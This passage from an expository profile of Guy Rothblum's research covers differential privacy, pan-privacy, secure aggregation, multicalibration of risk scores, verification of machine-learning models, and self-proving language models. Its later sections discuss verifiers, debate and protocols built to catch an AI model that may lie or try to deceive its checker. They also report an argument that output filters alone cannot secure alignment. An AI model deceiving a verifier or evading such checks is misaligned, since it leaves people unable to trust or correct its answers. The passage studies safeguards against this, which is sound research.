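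Thirty yes-or-no facts per person give about a billion possible record types. If the data holder corrects only errors of 10 percentage points or more, about 8,300 corrections are enough, whether analysts ask ten thousand questions or ten billion.

When the answer comes from the guess, the data holder reveals nothing new from the data except that the guess was close enough. Hardt and Rothblum showed that this reduces privacy only in borderline rounds, where the noisy difference is near or above the threshold. Each borderline round has at least a one-in-six chance of causing a correction, so there cannot be many more borderline rounds than corrections. They then bounded the total privacy loss with an argument like the one behind the composition theorem.

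With probability at least 1 − β, all k answers are accurate to within

α = O( log(1/δ) · (log N)^(1/4) · (log k + log(1/β)) / (ε√n) ).

The error depends on the number of questions, k, only through log k, which doubles when k goes from a thousand to a million. As the database size, n, grows, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as sampling error in a survey.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the data holder must go through all N record types for each question. This is feasible when records contain 30 yes-or-no facts, but not 100. In 2009 Dwork, Naor, Reingold, Rothblum and Vadhan had shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that general methods for producing an artificial database cannot avoid this kind of computational burden. Hardt and Rothblum's method runs much faster if no record type is too common. Otherwise it still protects privacy, but its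 answers may be inaccurate. Hardt, Ligett and McSherry later developed a simpler version in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, which was more accurate than existing techniques in tests on real data.

### When someone seizes the memory

These methods assume that the data holder can keep the raw records safe. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) describes a case where that assumption failed. Major League Baseball collected urine samples for a statistical study of drug use. Investigators later used them in a criminal inquiry into a laboratory, and 104 players who had tested positive lost their privacy.

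Rothblum and his collaborators proposed pan-privacy. An algorithm that processes data as it arrives is pan-private if everything it publishes and the contents of its memory when someone seizes it together satisfy differential privacy. The guarantee covers all of a person's appearances in the data, however many there are.

One of their algorithms estimates what share of a population has used a service at least once. It picks a random sample of people and keeps one bit for each, initially set by a fair coin flip. Each time a person in the sample uses the service, the algorithm sets their bit again, to 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/4. This probability is the same after every use, so the bit does not reveal how often the person used the service. With ε = 0.4, the chance of a 1 is 50% for people who never used the service and 60% for everyone else. If 53% of the bits are 1, about 30% of the sample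 used it. The algorithm adds a little noise to this figure before publishing it. *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation* (2021) points out that the algorithm is stricter than necessary, because it does not use all of the privacy loss it is allowed.

The bits protect people against only one intrusion. An intruder who copies the memory twice and finds that someone's bit has changed knows that this person appeared in the data between the two copies. Dwork and colleagues proved that, for this problem, no algorithm with finite memory can be accurate and also protect privacy against two unannounced intrusions. They noted that encryption would help if the key were stored secretly, but a court could demand the key too.

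### An intruder on the device

In 2025 Rothblum and three Apple colleagues returned to the problem in a setting where the key can be kept elsewhere. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) describes a public library computer that reports statistics, such as whether an application has crashed, to a central server. A later user who inspects the computer's memory should learn nothing about what an earlier user did.

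Suppose a server must estimate on how many of n devices an event happened at least once over T time steps. If no intruder can read the devices' memory, each device can store one bit and report it at the end, with some chance of reporting a random bit instead, and the server's estimate is off by about √n. If an intruder can read the memory after every step and may have unlimited computing power, the error must be at least proportional to √(nT) (for ε = 1 and large T). For a million devices and 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, the error rises from about 1,000 devices to 100,000.

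The error grows because the memory can never clearly record what happened at any step. At best, it holds the equivalent of one noisy bit per step. Over T steps, the number of 1s among these bits varies by about √T by chance, while a single real event changes it by less than 1 on average.

The remedy is public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. The server keeps the private key, and each device has only the public one. The device starts with an encrypted 0. At each step, it replaces its encrypted bit with a new encrypted 1 if the event happens, and otherwise rerandomises the bit it has, turning it into a different-looking encryption of the same bit. The memory changes either way, so the intruder cannot tell whether the event happened. At the end, the device either rerandomises its encrypted bit and sends it, or sends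 an encrypted random bit. The server decrypts the reports and corrects the total for the random bits.

This brings the error back to about √n. It does not contradict the impossibility result, because the encryption only has to resist intruders with limited computing power. The method also assumes that the intruder is not working with the server and cannot watch the device while someone is using it. The paper proved that public-key encryption is necessary, because anyone who had an accurate method with this level of protection could use it to build a public-key encryption scheme. Rothblum and Naor's 2005 paper on memory checking had proved the same kind of result for one-way functions.

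### Adding up vectors that no server can read

Rothblum's other Apple papers are about statistics and machine-learning updates from many devices. Each device can add enough noise to protect its own report, so that users don't have to trust anyone, but this gives poor results. The results are better if a central server adds the noise, but then users have to trust the server with their data. Talwar and colleagues proposed an intermediate system that gives the server only an anonymous total over a random subset of devices.

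One way to compute such a total is to split every number between two servers. In arithmetic that wraps around at 101, a device can split the number 7 into a random share of 60 for one server and 48 for the other, since 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps around to 7. Each share on its own is a random number. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all devices, and adding the two sums gives the total. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, works this way.

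The same secrecy lets a dishonest device send huge numbers that ruin the total. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) lets the servers check that a device's vector (its list of numbers) is not too long, without seeing the vector. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The device acts as the prover and the servers as verifiers.

Known techniques can check the sum of squares, but only in wraparound arithmetic. In the small example above, a vector with entries 10 and 1 has a sum of squares of 101, which counts as 0, so the vector would pass the check as if its length were zero. Earlier methods avoided this by making the device share every binary digit of every entry separately, which multiplies the amount of data it sends.

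PINE instead tests for wraparound directly. It multiplies each entry by a random choice of −1, 0 or 1 and adds the results. For a short vector, the total is almost always small. If the sum of squares has wrapped around, the vector must be very long, and the total is likely to be large. After several tests, the device has to prove only that a few numbers are small, however many entries the vector has.

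The table shows how much extra data the device has to send, compared with sending the shares without any check.

| Entries in the vector | Earlier method | PINE | PINE, relaxed secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 1,500% | 22% | 4.77% |
| 100,000 | over 1,500% | 3.18% | 1.46% |
| 1 million | over 1,500% | 0.49% | 0.32% |
| 10 million | over 1,500% | 0.13% | 12.63% |

For a vector with a million entries, the shares take up 8 megabytes. PINE adds about 40 kilobytes, while the earlier method adds more than 120 megabytes. In the relaxed version, the proof can leak a little about the vector, within a limit set by differential privacy. The relaxed version's overhead jumps in the last row because every share then needs larger numbers.

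A rival system, Prio+, needs even less data from each device, but its servers must first carry out a resource-intensive cryptographic set-up. PINE does not keep the data secret if the two servers cooperate. Its length check limits the damage a dishonest device can do but does not prevent it, since the device can still send a false vector that is short enough to pass.

PINE still requires each device to send data for every entry in its vector. *PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) has each device send only a random selection of blocks from the vector, which greatly reduces communication with almost no loss of accuracy for the same level of privacy.

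### Research and deployment at Apple

Apple uses differential privacy in its products. Feldman and colleagues cite Apple's work on finding popular emojis, published in 2017, and the Covid-19 statistics it collected with Google, described in 2021. Both came before Rothblum's first paper with an Apple team. It is much less clear whether Apple uses any of his methods. Feldman and colleagues present local pan-privacy as a research result and do not say that any product uses it. PINE and PREAMBLE may be in use, but Apple does not appear to have said so.

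Deployed systems can also fail in ways that the theorems do not cover. In 2026, security researchers audited nine mechanisms in Apple's software and found that five violated differential privacy. The proofs assume exact random noise, but computers round the noise they generate, and the rounding can reveal information about the data.

Rothblum's latest known privacy papers are the two from March 2025. Apple (2026) lists two dozen papers and talks from its privacy workshop that year, none under his name.

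## When can a prediction or a trained model be trusted?

A hospital can estimate each patient's risk of a disease, but it can only observe who falls ill, not the risk itself. Such estimates are usually tested for calibration, which means that among patients with an estimated risk of v, a fraction of about v should fall ill.

A calibrated score can still be badly wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of falling ill, and 200 of them do, so the score is calibrated. If the patients belong to two groups of 500, and 50 people fall ill in the first group and 150 in the second, the correct scores were 10% and 30%. The model overstated the risk for everyone in the first group and understated it for everyone in the second.

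### Calibration within every group

Rothblum, Omer Reingold, Hébert-Johnson and Kim proposed a stronger test, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The paper covers lenders as well as hospitals. A bank could give every member of a poor community the same low score. If that score matches the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community, but it shuts out the members who would repay.

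Multicalibration is defined for a collection C of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, for every score v, the members of S who receive v have an average true probability within α of v. The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of the group, because some scores go to too few people to check. The predictor is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. The collection can include every large group that a simple computation can pick out, such as all combinations of four personal attributes, legally protected or not.

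Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such a predictor:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%.
2. Pick a group and a score, and find the group's members who currently have roughly that score. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average score with the share of them who had the outcome in the data. If the gap is too large, shift all their scores by the gap.
4. Repeat until no group and score show a large gap.

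In the hospital example, step 3 would lower the first group's scores from 20% to 10% and raise the second group's to 30%.

The algorithm always stops, even though groups overlap and correcting one group's scores can make another's less accurate. The proof uses the sum of (pᵢ − xᵢ)² over the whole population, where pᵢ is a person's true probability and xᵢ is their current score. If m people have scores that are off by ν on average, shifting them by ν reduces this sum by mν². Lowering the first group's scores reduces it by 500 × 0.1² = 5. For a population of N people, the sum starts at N/4 or less and cannot be negative. So if the algorithm corrects only average errors of at least 5 percentage points that affect at least 1% of the population, it makes at most 10,000 corrections, however many groups there are. Estimating the averages from a sample raises this limit by a constant factor.

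Every correction also brings the scores closer to the truth overall, so multicalibrating an existing model barely reduces its accuracy. Its average squared error rises by less than 6α. The greater drawback is computation time, because the algorithm has to go through all the groups. Under cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any general method must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups.

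The algorithm decides which people to check next after seeing earlier results, so it could fit quirks of its sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevented this with differential privacy, adapting the guess-checking method that Hardt and Rothblum designed in 2010 for answering questions about personal data. If the final scores barely depend on any one person's record, they cannot fit the sample closely, so they should stay calibrated for new people.

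### A test on medical risk scores

Rothblum later helped test the algorithm on two risk calculators that doctors already used. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, and to FRAX, which estimates the risk of bone fractures. The study used past records of 1,021,041 patients for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 1,116,324 for FRAX. It defined subpopulations by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

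Both calculators were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subpopulations. Barda and colleagues compared average predicted risk with the observed rate in each subpopulation, and measured how much the result varied between subpopulations. The algorithm reduced this variance by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and by 94.3% for FRAX. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical spread fell by less, about 89% and 76%. The algorithm only adjusts the calculators' output, so the calculators themselves did not have to change. The study compared predictions with past outcomes and did not test whether better scores would have led to better treatment.

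### Predictions that pass for reality

A weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain can be checked against many similar days, but a patient with a unique medical history has no such comparison group. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) therefore asked whether an observer could tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. Predictions are outcome indistinguishable for a class of observers if no observer in that class can do so. When observers see each person's data, outcome and prediction, outcome indistinguishability is essentially the same as multicalibration. The test becomes stricter if observers can also query the predictor on other people or read its code.

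Multicalibration has also been useful in pure theory. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) used it to strengthen a classic result called the hardcore lemma. According to the lemma, if simple programs often fail to compute a function, there is a sizeable set of inputs on which they can do little better than guess.

### How much data it takes

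*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established how much data multicalibration needs, which had been unknown for years. To bring the average calibration error in every group down to ε, about 1/ε³ labelled examples are necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the same measure of error, the original guarantee for the 2017 algorithm requires about 1/ε⁷. Calibration without groups needs only about 1/ε². For an error of 1%, that is roughly ten thousand examples, compared with a million for multicalibration.

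The extra data is needed when the number of groups grows as the target error shrinks. For a fixed number of groups, the number of examples needed still grows as 1/ε², though the constant can be large. A weaker guarantee requires less data. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) showed that about 1/ε^2.5 examples are enough for scores that are calibrated overall and correct on average in each group, as long as the number of groups is not extremely large.

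### Accurate scores and fair decisions

The main objection to multicalibration as a standard of fairness is that accurate scores are not enough to decide what anyone should do with them. In the hospital example, the corrected scores are 10% for one group and 30% for the other. If doctors give a preventive drug to everyone above 20%, the whole second group gets it and nobody in the first does. The 50 people in the first group who will fall ill go without it, while 350 people in the second take it unnecessarily. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but whether the rule is fair depends on other things, such as the drug's side effects and who is harmed by mistakes.

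Some researchers instead require balance, which means that people who fall ill have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who stay healthy. Outside special cases, no predictor can satisfy both balance and calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defended calibration with an example about the weather. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rains, but they violate balance, because the forecast chance of rain on dry days is 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the imbalance isn't a sign of bias.

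This defence works when the difference between the groups is natural, as with weather or an inherited disease. It is weaker for loans, where past discrimination may have lowered a group's income and so its ability to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that multicalibration does not address unfair data and that preferential treatment may sometimes be justified, and they suggested studying corrections to multicalibrated scores. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum later studied a different standard of fairness, under which people who are similar for the task at hand should be treated similarly.

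Medical researchers have treated improving scores within subgroups and missing fewer cases in them as separate problems. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, a 2025 study, tested multicalibration for the first and a different method for the second.

### Checking a model with less data than training it

A client who buys a trained model may want to know whether it performs nearly as well as the best possible model of its type. The client can measure the model's error rate with a modest random sample. Checking that no other model of that type would do clearly better is much harder, and might require as much data as training a model from scratch.

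In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) asked whether the seller, as a prover who may lie, could prove the model's quality to a client, the verifier, who has less data. For some types of model, verifying takes much less data than learning. One such model is a rule that flags a blood reading if it falls within any of several ranges. Learning this rule takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, a standard measure of complexity that equals twice the number of ranges in this case. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja (2022) improved the original protocol so that the client needs only about √d examples, and proved that no protocol can do better. With 5,000 ranges, the client needs about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring factors that depend on the required accuracy.

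Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that the verifier can sometimes use data that is easier to obtain than the prover's. For functions built from a small number of simple patterns, the prover needs labels for inputs it chooses, while the verifier needs only random examples. But they described another class of functions for which checking takes nearly as many examples as learning.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, later applied similar ideas to audits in which the auditor must pay experts to grade a model's outputs. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 10,000 graded outputs to estimate the average grade to within 1 percentage point. Instead, the auditor can pick 10,000 cases at random, have the model's owner grade them all, and regrade a few hundred. If the owner's average is off by 1 point, at least 1% of the grades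 must be false, and regrading 300 at random will catch a false one about 95% of the time. The auditor still has to collect the 10,000 cases, so the method saves money mainly when grading is the expensive part. Couteau and colleagues showed how to use it to audit accuracy, group fairness and calibration.

### Models that prove each answer

An audit can show that a model is right 99% of the time, but not whether a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), which Rothblum wrote with Amit, Goldwasser and one other colleague, proposed training "self-proving" models, which answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

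The proposal combines an average guarantee about the model with a guarantee about the verifier that holds for every question. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer to a randomly chosen question with probability at least β, so this guarantee depends on which questions people ask. On any question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whichever model produced it, even one designed to deceive the verifier. Users can therefore rely on an accepted answer without trusting the model or the company that trained it.

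Amit and colleagues tested the idea on computing the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. By this equation, any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. No proof exists for a wrong answer, so in this case s is zero.

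They compared several ways of training a small language model with 6.3 million parameters:

- **Transcript learning** trains the model to imitate records of successful proofs. Someone has to produce these records, which is feasible if the task has a doubly efficient interactive proof, such as those from Rothblum's 2008 and 2016 papers, because the honest prover then runs in a reasonable time.
- **Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback** needs no such records. The model attempts a proof, and if the verifier accepts it, training makes every step of that attempt more likely. The model must already succeed some of the time, so Amit and colleagues used this method after transcript learning.
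- **Annotated transcript learning** adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the records.

The numbers to be divided went up to 10,000, and the test used 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
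| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. An accepted answer is certain to be right, but a rejection is weak evidence of an error unless the model is good at writing proofs. Verifier feedback helped but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The annotated method worked best, and the model also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than its training records contained.

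The theory behind the training methods is less complete. Amit and colleagues proved that transcript learning succeeds with a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof's length, which is one reason to want short proofs. But the theorem requires convexity, a condition that neural networks generally do not meet. They left open whether a similar guarantee holds for verifier feedback.

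They also describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way of training language models, as an implementation of their verifier feedback method. The two are closely related, but the general idea is older. By 2022 researchers were already training models to write code by rewarding programs that passed automatic tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often checks answers against known solutions during training, so users who ask a new question still get no proof that the answer is correct.

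### When no verifier exists

Self-proving models work only for tasks that have a verifier, which a person must design and prove sound. Verifiers exist for arithmetic and for formal mathematics, where programs such as Lean check proofs line by line. There is no such verifier for judging whether a legal contract serves a client well. The current training methods also require a separate model for each task.

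Kalai, who had written the 2008 protocol with Goldwasser and Rothblum, later tried with two colleagues to extend doubly efficient proofs to tasks that depend on human judgement (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). AI safety researchers had mostly approached such tasks through debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate assumes that the models are equally capable and that one is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi wanted a method that works with a single model that may be lying.

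Chen and colleagues treat the task as a program that sometimes stops to ask a person a question. The 2008 protocol cannot handle this because it needs every step written out as mathematics. No protocol can work for all such programs, since if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the program is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers change.

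The AI model then lists all the questions and answers and uses an interactive proof of proximity to prove that they lead to the claimed result. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson helped to develop this kind of proof in their 2013 paper. The verifier reads only a small part of the list and asks a real person the few questions it reads. Further proofs show that the questions are the right ones. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the number of human judgements needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, however many questions the program asks.

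This is a theoretical result, and robustness is a demanding condition. A contract that one bad clause can ruin is not robust. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but a few wrong answers about the same clause could still change the outcome, so the verifier would need at least about as many judgements as there are clauses.

### Positions on AI

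Rothblum has taken positions on AI in several joint papers, so it is unclear how strongly he holds each one himself. In the most specific, Dwork, Rothblum and colleagues argued that if courts use algorithms to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query those algorithms on cases of their choice. They proved, under plausible assumptions, that some predictors can pass every test based on past predictions and still fail once auditors can choose the cases.

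Hébert-Johnson and colleagues doubted that any single definition of fairness could suit every situation. Amit and colleagues wrote that users should not have to take a language model's answer on good faith, and they trusted a simple verifier instead of the model. In 2025 Rothblum, Goldwasser, Reingold and other colleagues argued that external filters on a model's inputs or outputs cannot by themselves secure alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves as people intend.
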